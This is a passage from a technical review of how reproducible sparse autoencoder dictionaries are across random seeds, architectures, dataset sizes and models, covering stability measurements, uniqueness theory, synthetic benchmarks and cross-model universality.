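In the other study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and compared two seeds by maximum decoder cosine similarity. Ordinary SAEs learned similar latents from both seeds.

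These studies differ from the Pythia experiment in several ways at once, and some of the differences matter much more than others:

- **Architecture** has a clear effect. When Paulo and Belrose trained different types of SAE on GPT-2, the types with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK, even at similar sparsity.
- **Width** also matters within one model, and Paulo and Belrose cite it as a reason for the higher earlier figures. It doesn't explain the result of Braun and colleagues, whose SAEs started with 46,080 latents, about 26,000 of which stayed in use.
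- **One-to-one matching** explains little, given the 0.978 overlap. Requiring the encoders to match as well could lower the rate more, because encoder directions also depend on a latent's neighbours.
- **Seed control** probably isn't the cause. The Pythia and GPT-2 TopK experiments both kept the data and its order fixed, which should if anything make agreement easier.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared architectures with the model, layer and width held fixed. (HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.)

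| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The first row implies an average match rate between 77% and 99%, which is compatible with the earlier reports of over 90%. So most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing ReLU SAEs with TopK SAEs. The stable ReLU dictionaries reconstruct less well at the same sparsity, but better reconstruction doesn't fully explain instability. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and has a third as many unstable latents.

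A small example shows why an L1 penalty and a low $k$ might both help. Suppose every activation is $(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the non-negative strengths of two features. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1). Both reconstruct every activation exactly with at most two active latents. For the activation (1, 1), for example, A uses strengths of 1 and 1, while B uses 1.67 and 2.33.

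A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has the same loss with either dictionary, so the seed can determine which one it learns, and the first latents of A and B have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. An L1 penalty favors A, because the activations sum to 2 in A and to 4 in B. Setting $k = 1$ also favors A, because A needs only one latent to reconstruct the input (1, 0), while B's best single latent leaves a squared error of 0.64. Real dictionaries are far more complicated, but the example fits the pattern in the table.

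Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs end to end. These SAEs had to preserve the model's output when their reconstruction replaced the activation, but didn't have to reconstruct the activation itself. They used 27.5 active latents, against 69.4 for an ordinary SAE with about the same increase in the model's loss, but learned quite different latents from different seeds. Adding a penalty for reconstruction errors in later layers restored the agreement between seeds. Many different dictionaries can evidently preserve the output, so a dictionary can describe a model's behaviour efficiently without being unique.

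### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

Comparisons between dictionaries can also mislead when the dictionaries share a seed. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) reported good matches between SAE latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that these SAEs shared a seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on it.

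As in the pruning experiments, latents that stay near a shared start will match after training. Even if they move far from it, the shared start could lead them to more similar solutions than different starts would.

Comparing the index numbers of matched latents is a simple way to check that two dictionaries started from independent random weights. If they did, a one-to-one matching should pair only about one latent with the latent of the same index in the other dictionary, whatever the width. Hundreds of such pairs would be a clear sign that the dictionaries shared starting weights.

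Gemma Scope is unsuitable for measuring uniqueness because it has no second seed to compare with. The lack of a second seed matters less for explaining or steering with a single SAE, although the latents may still be specific to that one seed. The stitching experiment by Leask and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B used two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths. A shared seed gives these SAEs overlapping starting weights only if the software starts filling the larger arrays with the same numbers it used for the smaller ones. If it does, latents in the two SAEs would look more alike than they should, and fewer would count as novel.

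### What unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. An average unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens and a stable one on 0.44%, so they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference. Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token loss. Removing the stable ones did clearly more damage, even though there were fewer of them.

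The factor of four strengthens the result because it more than compensates for the difference in frequency. These figures also imply that only about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable, and about 38 are stable. Someone reading the active latents on a piece of text therefore sees few unstable ones, even though a tenth of the dictionary is unstable. The transport results are consistent with this, since latents with little energy contribute more than their share of the disagreement between seeds.

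Unstable latents also tend to fire on different things from stable ones. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Typical unstable latents fire on words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran", whereas typical stable ones fire on reflexive pronouns or expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

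These percentages cover only latents whose explanations scored above 0.7, which about 1,020 of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents in the SAE did. Orphans with good explanations are therefore common in GPT-2 too. But many of them represent fragments of spelling, so their absence from another run is less worrying than if they represented deception.

### Subspaces that recur without their latents

An unstable latent might have no counterpart in the second SAE because that SAE doesn't cover the same part of activation space, or because it divides that part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the latter, using three kinds of geometric evidence.

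They first trained a linear classifier to predict from a latent's decoder direction whether the latent is unstable. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable. The classifier did almost as well on an SAE with a different seed, so unstable latents occupy a similar region in each run. This seems the strongest of the three results, because a classifier that had only memorised individual latents would fail on the new seed.

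They also found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accurately describe the unstable latents of other runs. They estimated that unstable latents effectively fill 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents.

Group size could explain part of this last difference. There are about 1,600 unstable latents and 8,550 stable ones, and a smaller set of random directions fills a space less evenly. Under one common definition, random sets of these sizes would have effective dimensions of 79% and 96% of the full space. The shared region is low-dimensional only relative to the whole space, since 59% of 768 is more than 450 dimensions.

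To show that the proposed mechanism can work, the researchers built a synthetic model with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. The group of latents assigned to the plane still spanned a similar subspace in each run.

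This happens because many sets of directions in a plane can produce the same sums. For example, two perpendicular directions still span the same plane after both are turned by 60 degrees within it, but a latent in one pair may have no match at 0.7 in the other.

Rotation alone probably doesn't explain the 25% figure, though. In a plane, a random direction has about a 25% chance of being within 46 degrees of a given latent (a cosine of 0.7). If the second SAE had 20 latents scattered over the plane, at least one would almost certainly be that close. So the SAEs must have had very few latents in the plane, or latents that mix it with other directions. Rotation is a more natural explanation in a region with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are almost never that close.

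A recurring subspace also shows only that two SAEs use the same region of activation space, not that their latents fire on the same inputs. Li's experiments on vision models tested this stronger claim. When a latent in the first SAE had no good match in the second, even weighted sums of the second SAE's latents rarely reproduced its effect. The two results are compatible because the same plane can hold two sets of latents that respond to different text.

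### More training data

Longer training makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the unstable fraction fell early, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The stable fraction was still rising at that point, but more slowly.

The comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens cover the other end of the scale. Under the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used, the shares of latents that matched the reference include:

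| Model | SAE | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 14.9% |

ReLU SAEs again agree more than BatchTopK SAEs, especially with little data. Reconstruction converges much sooner than the latents do. On Gemma, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, scoring 0.007 lower on a scale where 1 is perfect. Good reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence that a longer run would keep the same latents.

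These percentages measure how well short runs match a long one, not how well runs from different seeds match each other. If the runs shared starting weights, as seems likely, dictionaries trained from different seeds would probably match even less.

It's also unclear whether the effect comes from the extra data or the extra training. Ghosh and colleagues say that they use each activation once and keep the number of optimisation steps fixed, but both can't be true if the batch size stays the same. With batches of 2,048, using each activation once gives about 2,400 updates for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million.

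They also prove that, as the dataset grows, SAEs trained on part of it end up with the same latents as SAEs trained on all of it. The proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same latents and that training finds one of them. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which more data would be enough, but it doesn't show that those conditions hold. Experiments with different seeds test them.

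### Training for agreement

Researchers have tried several ways to make dictionaries more reproducible. Some restrict the latents, as archetypal SAEs do by tying each direction to typical examples in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text. They also tried a loss that gives more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This loss reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse.

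Their own method pools the latents of many SAEs, drops near-duplicates, keeps the 16,384 that recur most often, and briefly trains the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. This dictionary reconstructs almost as well as an ordinary SAE. On standard benchmarks, it scores slightly better for finding known concepts in single latents (0.673 against 0.656) and for automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818), but worse on two tests of targeted intervention.

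During the brief training, some of the selected latents moved towards directions that recur less often. The reconstruction loss alone seems to favour some unstable directions, which suggests that they don't result only from a poor random start.

*Beyond SAEs* changes how the dictionary learns. An ordinary encoder has to estimate all the activations in one pass, using fixed weights. The new method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best sparse code for each input:

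$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}\,a - b_{dec}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

It then refits the strengths of the selected latents without the L1 penalty, which undoes the shrinkage, and it updates the dictionary. A second penalty discourages latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions. In the two-feature example above, the L1 term would favour dictionary A's codes, and the refitting would restore their full strength.

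Choi, Lim and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models, with three widths, three sparsity levels and three seeds each. After one-to-one matching, ConSDL had a mean decoder cosine of 0.84 and a mean correlation between activations of 0.78, which are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the other six methods. Against the strongest competitor on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%, so ConSDL mainly improves agreement in when the latents fire, with only a marginal improvement in their directions.

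The advantage is largest for wide dictionaries. In dictionaries with 12,288 latents trained on the vision model CLIP, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their counterparts in the other two runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. But ConSDL trains more slowly because it searches for a code for every input, and the researchers haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

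### Whether forced agreement is evidence

Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, can give the same result on every run without finding the true features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and they vary independently and equally. Every run returns roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), neither of which is a feature. The first has a cosine of 0.89 with both features, so it would count as a match for each at a threshold of 0.7.

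Agreement is least informative when the training objective rewards it. Paulo and Belrose cite a method by Marks and colleagues (2024) that trains two SAEs with different seeds together and pushes them to align. A high match rate within such a pair shows only that the training worked. A fairer test would be to train two pairs separately and compare an SAE from one pair with an SAE from the other. Pooled dictionaries can be tested the same way, by checking whether two pools built from separate sets of seeds contain the same latents.

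Duplicates can inflate agreement as well. If both runs contain many copies of one easy direction, one-to-one matching pairs the copies with each other and the average rises. The ablations in *Beyond SAEs* show how large this effect can be:

| Model | Version of ConSDL | Mean decoder cosine | Duplicate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Without the similarity penalty | 0.85 | 5,564 |
| CLIP | Full method | 0.78 | 1 |
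| Pythia-160M | Without the similarity penalty | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| Pythia-160M | Full method | 0.81 | 0 |

The versions with higher scores are the worse dictionaries. A study that reports only the mean cosine would choose them.

The best evidence that agreement tracks real features comes from synthetic data, where the true features are known. Choi and colleagues tested the methods in 16 settings that varied in the number of features and in how unequal their frequencies were. Agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations.

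But these correlations pool easy and hard settings. With more features or more uneven frequencies, most methods recover the features less well and agree less between runs. This produces a correlation even if agreement is a poor guide to which method is better in a given setting. The data are also exact sparse sums of directions, as the methods assume.

Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If two runs reconstruct equally well but contain different latents, at least one of them can't be the unique dictionary. Agreement is persuasive only when it extends to something the method didn't force, such as the latents' effects on the model's output. It should also disappear when the SAEs are trained on a model with random weights, as it did for ordinary TopK SAEs on a random GPT-2. This check matters more for methods that train for agreement, because a strong enough constraint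 could make even SAEs on a random model agree.

Even genuine agreement between seeds at one width doesn't show that the latents will stay the same at another. A ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 latents on CLIP has a single latent for golden retrievers, while a dictionary with 12,288 has six related latents, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both widths, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. In this example, ConSDL agrees best across seeds but changes more with width than the other two methods.

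## Theory and synthetic data with known features

We don't know a language model's true features, so comparing two SAEs can't show that either one is right. Some researchers therefore work out mathematically when only one sparse dictionary can fit the data. Others generate data from features they chose and check whether an SAE finds them.

### When only one dictionary fits

Song and colleagues start from a result in dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs come. Let $D$ be the matrix with columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$. It meets the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries,

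$$D f = D f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

Every activation has at most one exact code with $k$ or fewer nonzero entries if and only if the dictionary's spark is greater than $2k$. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns.

The toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3, because any three vectors in a plane are dependent. It meets the condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. For example, the activation (1.3, 1.6) equals both $1.3\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$ and $0.1\,d_1 + 2\,d_3$.

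The uniqueness theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt from Hillar and Sommer, concerns two dictionaries of the same width that both meet the condition. If both reproduce the same data exactly with at most $k$ active latents, and the data contain enough different combinations, then

$$D' = D\,P\,\Lambda, \qquad f' = \Lambda^{-1}P^{\top} f$$

Here $P$ reorders the latents and $\Lambda$ rescales each of them, so the dictionaries differ only in order and scale.

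The case $k = 2$ shows why varied combinations help. Inputs that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and so do inputs that combine features 1 and 3. The two planes cross in a single line, which is the direction of feature 1.

### Which conditions trained SAEs break

TopK SAEs have at most $k$ active latents on every input, while ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs control the number only on average. None of these SAEs reconstructs its inputs exactly.

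Whether a trained dictionary meets the spark condition depends on the directions of its latents. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 769, which allows $k$ up to 384. But a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and an exact blend of the two has a spark of at most 3 in any number of dimensions, so it fails the condition at $k = 2$. The 20 features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in one plane fail it for the same reason.

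The theorem also assumes $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitably chosen samples, which is about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents and $k = 20$. Song and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 500 million tokens. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but then the theorem no longer guarantees uniqueness.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training itself encourages the spark condition. Their proof uses what they call the round-trip property. If the decoder maps a code with at most $k$ active entries to an activation, the encoder maps that activation back to the same code. This property implies the spark condition because the encoder returns only one code per activation, so two different such codes can't produce the same activation.

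The proof is valid, but an ordinary SAE with more latents than dimensions can't have the round-trip property when $k$ is 2 or more. Its encoder is linear before it selects the largest values. To return $f_1$ from $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$ at every strength, the encoder's first row $w_1$ must satisfy $w_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $w_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$. Any two latents can be active together, so each row must be perpendicular to every other latent's direction. That is possible only if all $m$ directions are linearly independent, and at most $n$ directions can be linearly independent in $n$ dimensions. The uniqueness theorem still holds because it doesn't involve an encoder, but it explains agreement between TopK SAEs less well than the argument suggests.

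### Recovering features that researchers chose

In their main synthetic test, Song and colleagues drew 16 random feature directions in 8 dimensions. Each of the 50,000 samples combined three of the features, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. The SAEs had 16 latents, and the TopK SAE had the correct $k$ of 3. The researchers measured recovery with the PW-MCC formula, using the true features in place of a second SAE's dictionary.

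The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, scored 0.63. Across five seeds, agreement between runs rose with recovery during training and ended at a similar level. Song and colleagues conclude that PW-MCC can stand in for recovery when the true features are unknown.

The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance, because two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score roughly 0.6 after one-to-one matching on absolute cosines. The SAE therefore seems to have recovered almost nothing.

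The design may also have favoured TopK. About half of the true strengths were negative, and a ReLU latent can't represent a negative strength, so a standard SAE would need 32 latents instead of 16. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof returns signed values. If the encoder in the experiment did too, some of TopK's advantage came from handling signs and not from a strict limit on active latents.

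In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only positive strengths. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct width and average sparsity. Every feature was equally common in one version of the data, while frequencies in the other ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6%.

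| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK had latents matching only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies were uneven, all four types explained about 71%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has recovered the features. The strict limit in TopK does seem to help when the data are sparse sums.

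When feature frequencies were uneven, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, so the percentage of features recovered understates the share of activations they captured. If each SAE found exactly the most common features, the top 7–9% would account for 50–59% of all feature activations, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. TopK's result is therefore nearly complete for reading the active latents on typical text, but much less useful for finding a rare feature.

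### Too many latents, too few, and uneven frequencies

Song and colleagues also tested TopK SAEs whose width didn't match the number of features, with eight features active at a time:

| True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An SAE with spare latents can learn several good approximations to one feature, and different runs may learn different ones. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. The two scores also cover different latents, because recovery averages the best 80 pairs while agreement averages all 160. If the 80 latents that match true features also agreed between runs at 0.90, an average of 0.64 for the other 80 would give the overall 0.77.

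With too few latents, the recovery score is not very informative. In a 20-dimensional version of this comparison, recovery was 0.74 and agreement was 0.62. Eighty random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 features and about 0.5 against 80 other random directions. Recovery exceeds agreement here largely because each latent has ten times as many candidates to match.

To imitate language, in which a few concepts are common and most are rare, they divided the 800 features into ten clusters with unequal probabilities. Each sample used features from one cluster. The number of latents that went to cluster $i$, with probability $p_i$, was approximately

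$$D_i = m\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4$$

Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get a disproportionately large share of the latents. In one setting, $\beta$ was 1.34 and the most common cluster was ten times as likely as the rarest, so the formula gives them about 36 and 1.6 of the 80 latents, a ratio of 22. Recovery was also better for the common clusters.

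Song and colleagues suggest that frequent concepts get as many latents as they need, or more, while rare ones must share, which would explain why frequent latents agree best between seeds. The ten-cluster test can't show a surplus of latents, however, because each cluster has 80 features and the whole SAE has only 80 latents. In a larger test with 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters, the link between frequency and agreement grew stronger as the SAE widened from 80 to 10,000 latents. That test used only 100,000 training examples, so many of the clusters would have appeared once or not at all, and some rare features weren't in the data.

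Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, consider such tests too small and unrealistic to compare architectures. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with uneven frequencies and correlated firing. It arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a child such as "dog" fires only when its parent "animal" does, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" never fire together. They recommend an SAE with 4,096 latents, because SAEs on real models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

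No architecture recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery scores despite poor reconstruction, but in Korznikov and colleagues' test they recovered almost nothing when the features were equally frequent. Matryoshka training favours general latents, which helps when the data is built from trees but helps little when the features are independent. The best architecture on synthetic data therefore depends on the structure the researchers built in, and nobody knows which structure a language model has.

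SAEs that select latents one at a time by matching pursuit reconstructed well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. A more powerful encoder can thus improve a dictionary's reconstruction while making its latents worse.

### The conflict over architecture

Song and colleagues then trained SAEs on language-model activations, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. For each type of SAE, they report the setting with the highest PW-MCC:

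| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

(A Gated SAE decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-Anneal starts from an L1 penalty and gradually turns it into something closer to a count of active latents.)

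TopK ranks first and the standard SAE last on both models. But on GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs do, and Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable.

The high TopK scores are easier to reconcile. A mean cosine of 0.82 doesn't contradict the 42% match rate that Paulo and Belrose found with a wider SAE and a stricter rule, because a high mean is compatible with a much lower match rate. Song and colleagues got their best result on Pythia with $k = 20$, the smallest of the six values they tried, and lower $k$ improved agreement in the GPT-2 studies too.

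The low score for standard SAEs is harder to explain. Width can't be the main reason, since Gerasimov and colleagues also used 16,384 latents. Song and colleagues' L1 penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, whereas many other SAEs fix that length at 1. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that the two versions have the same best solutions up to scale. The difference could therefore affect the score only by changing how training proceeds.

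Dead latents, which match at only about 0.15, seem the most likely cause of the standard SAE's low mean of 0.47. If its working latents had an average cosine of 0.85, about 54% of its latents would have to be dead to produce that mean. Song and colleagues report that on Pythia the standard and JumpReLU SAEs, the two types with the lowest scores, had more dead latents than the TopK and Gated SAEs. By contrast, 81% of latents were stable in one of Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, so few of the latents they counted can have been dead.

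Tuning may also have contributed. The standard SAE on Pythia did best at the largest penalty in the search, so a larger penalty might have worked better still. The choice of language model is another possible cause. Ghosh and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than BatchTopK on both Pythia and Gemma, although their runs probably shared starting weights. Training both types on one model at equal L0, then scoring them with and without dead latents, would do much to settle the question.

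### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength. Every activation that contains them is a multiple of $d_1 + d_2$, and a single latent in that direction reconstructs it perfectly. Training could produce that latent with every seed, giving a PW-MCC of 1, even though no latent represents either feature alone. Peng and colleagues' theory of recovery excludes this case by assuming that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

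In Song and colleagues' own experiments, agreement rose but recovery did not improve. They kept 800 equally common features but made the data more structured by dividing the features into more clusters. Going from 1 cluster to 100 raised agreement from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed at about 0.74.

A wrong choice of $k$ can have a similar effect. In a test with eight true features active at a time, recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell faster below 8 than above it. Song and colleagues therefore recommend setting $k$ slightly too high when in doubt. They also warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low and the SAE consistently finds an incomplete set of features. That warning could apply to their Pythia result, because choosing $k$ by agreement gave them the lowest value in the range.

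Dorrell works out what an L1 penalty does to any dictionary, whatever the true features are. The analysis drops the encoder and lets each input have its best non-negative code. At an optimum, no small change to the codes can lower the loss, and this restricts which latents can coexist. For two latents with a cosine of $c_{12}$, let $\mu_2$ be the mean activation of latent 2, and suppose latent 2 is sometimes off. Then

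$$\min_{f_1 = 0}\left(\frac{f_2}{\mu_2} - 1\right) \;\le\; -c_{12} \;\le\; \max_{f_1 = 0}\left(\frac{f_2}{\mu_2} - 1\right)$$

where the minimum and maximum run over inputs on which latent 1 is off. Independent sparse features pass easily. When latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes off too, which gives −1, and sometimes fires at more than twice its mean, which gives more than 1. Any cosine is then allowed.

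Now let latent 1 stand for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so both bounds are −1 and the cosine must be 1. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore can't contain both latents unless they have the same direction. It can contain "labrador" and "dogs other than labradors", which never fire together. This is splitting or absorption, and the L1 objective favors it in every seed, even if the language model represents "dog" as a single feature.

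On GPT-2 small, Dorrell tested 3,700 sufficiently active latents from an ordinary SAE and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French, German and code, and in other layers. For example, one latent for French loan words fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The results fit the theory, but the pairwise test is lenient, since a single strong firing of "labrador" without "dog" can be enough for the pair to pass. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

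High scores on standard benchmarks don't establish that an SAE's latents are correct either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with decoders or encoders kept at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72). Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds would expose the fully frozen decoders, because their latents would match only by chance.

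### Whether wider dictionaries approach the truth

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about width. They assume that true features exist and that the SAE has the right sparsity and comes close to the best possible reconstruction. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, numbering the features from most to least common. They prove that a dictionary of width $m$, smaller than the true number of features $M$, recovers feature $i$ whenever

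$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum is the combined frequency of the features that wouldn't fit even if the SAE learned the $m$ most common ones. Widening the SAE shrinks the sum, so the guarantee covers more features.

The guarantee covers few features. If $p_i$ falls as $1/i^2$, the number covered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so making the dictionary four times as wide only doubles it. Peng and colleagues recovered far more features in simulations than the guarantee covers.

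The theory predicts that SAEs trained on different text will share the features that occur often in both. Between SAEs of width 16,384 trained on five different selections of text, 26–59% of directions matched at a threshold of 0.7. For principal component analysis, at most 15% did. If the SAEs had the same starting weights, that could explain some of their overlap.

It also predicts that general features lost to splitting should return in sufficiently large SAEs. In SAEs on Google's gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues followed the latent that best represents "starts with a", and measured how often it fired on words with four longer prefixes:

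| Width | Active latents | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent on most of those words. The general latent returned at width 131,072, but that SAE also had four times as many active latents. When the researchers gave the narrower SAEs the same number, the dip disappeared. The splitting in this example therefore came mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, and extra width alone might not have reversed it.

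This is consistent with Dorrell's result about parents and children, because blending the two lowers an L1 penalty, while keeping them separate doesn't increase the loss of a TopK SAE that has active latents to spare.

Even when a TopK SAE recovers a parent and child, their directions may not be unique. If the child (feature 2) fires only with the parent (feature 1), then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

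$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

where $z$ stands for the strengths and $a$ for the directions. Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs. With perpendicular directions, the child's two versions have a cosine of 0.71 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.45 at $\lambda = 2$. Two SAEs could therefore fire identically and still fail a comparison of decoder directions, which is a reason to compare activations as well when features form hierarchies.

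Dorrell analyzes very wide dictionaries, which Peng and colleagues' theorem does not cover. Under an L1 penalty, an optimal dictionary of unlimited width blends latents until it has one for each direction from the decoder bias to a data point. With $N$ data points and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, every local optimum is also a global one, so runs could no longer get stuck at different losses. For 1,000 data points, that means at least 500,500 latents, and the resulting dictionary is closer to a list of the data than to a set of basic units.

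## Comparing dictionaries trained on different models

Decoder cosines have no fixed meaning between separately trained models, because nothing in a transformer forces the models to share coordinates. Suppose we multiply everything a model writes to its residual stream by a rotation matrix $R$, and undo the rotation in every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream. Each component still computes

$$(W R^{\top})(R\,x) = W x$$

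and the model's output stays the same, but every decoder direction $d$ has become $R\,d$. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counts this among the changes that leave a transformer the same in every observable sense, once the scaling weights of its normalisation layers have moved into the neighbouring matrices.

If two models are identical except for a random rotation of their activation spaces, a latent's best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.18. A low cosine between two models' latents is therefore no evidence that the models represent different things.

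Coordinates can also drift within a training run. McCann compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m at training steps 3,000 and 143,000. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.91 at the checkpoint it was trained on scored −0.86 at the other, far worse than always predicting the mean activation. This is only one layer of one model, but it suggests caution in comparing directions between checkpoints separated by long training.

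### Strong and weak universality

The claim that different models learn the same features has a strong and a weak version. Strong universality means that each feature in one model has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs. Weak universality concerns how the features are arranged. Lan and colleagues' version, analogous feature universality, allows SAEs on two models to learn different latents, as long as the spaces that the latents span become similar after a rotation or a comparable change of coordinates.

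Two dictionaries can match in their individual latents or in how those latents are arranged, and neither kind of match implies the other. Suppose two models both have latents for Monday and Tuesday that fire on exactly the same words, but the cosine between the two directions is 0.8 in one model and 0.1 in the other. The individual latents match, but their arrangement doesn't. Conversely, two dictionaries might each have a pair of perpendicular latents in the same plane, with one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. The plane and the angle between the latents are the same, but no latent in one dictionary has a close counterpart in the other.

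Bricken and colleagues thought their own comparison favoured the strong version. They wrote that their universality results suggest features have some existence beyond individual models.

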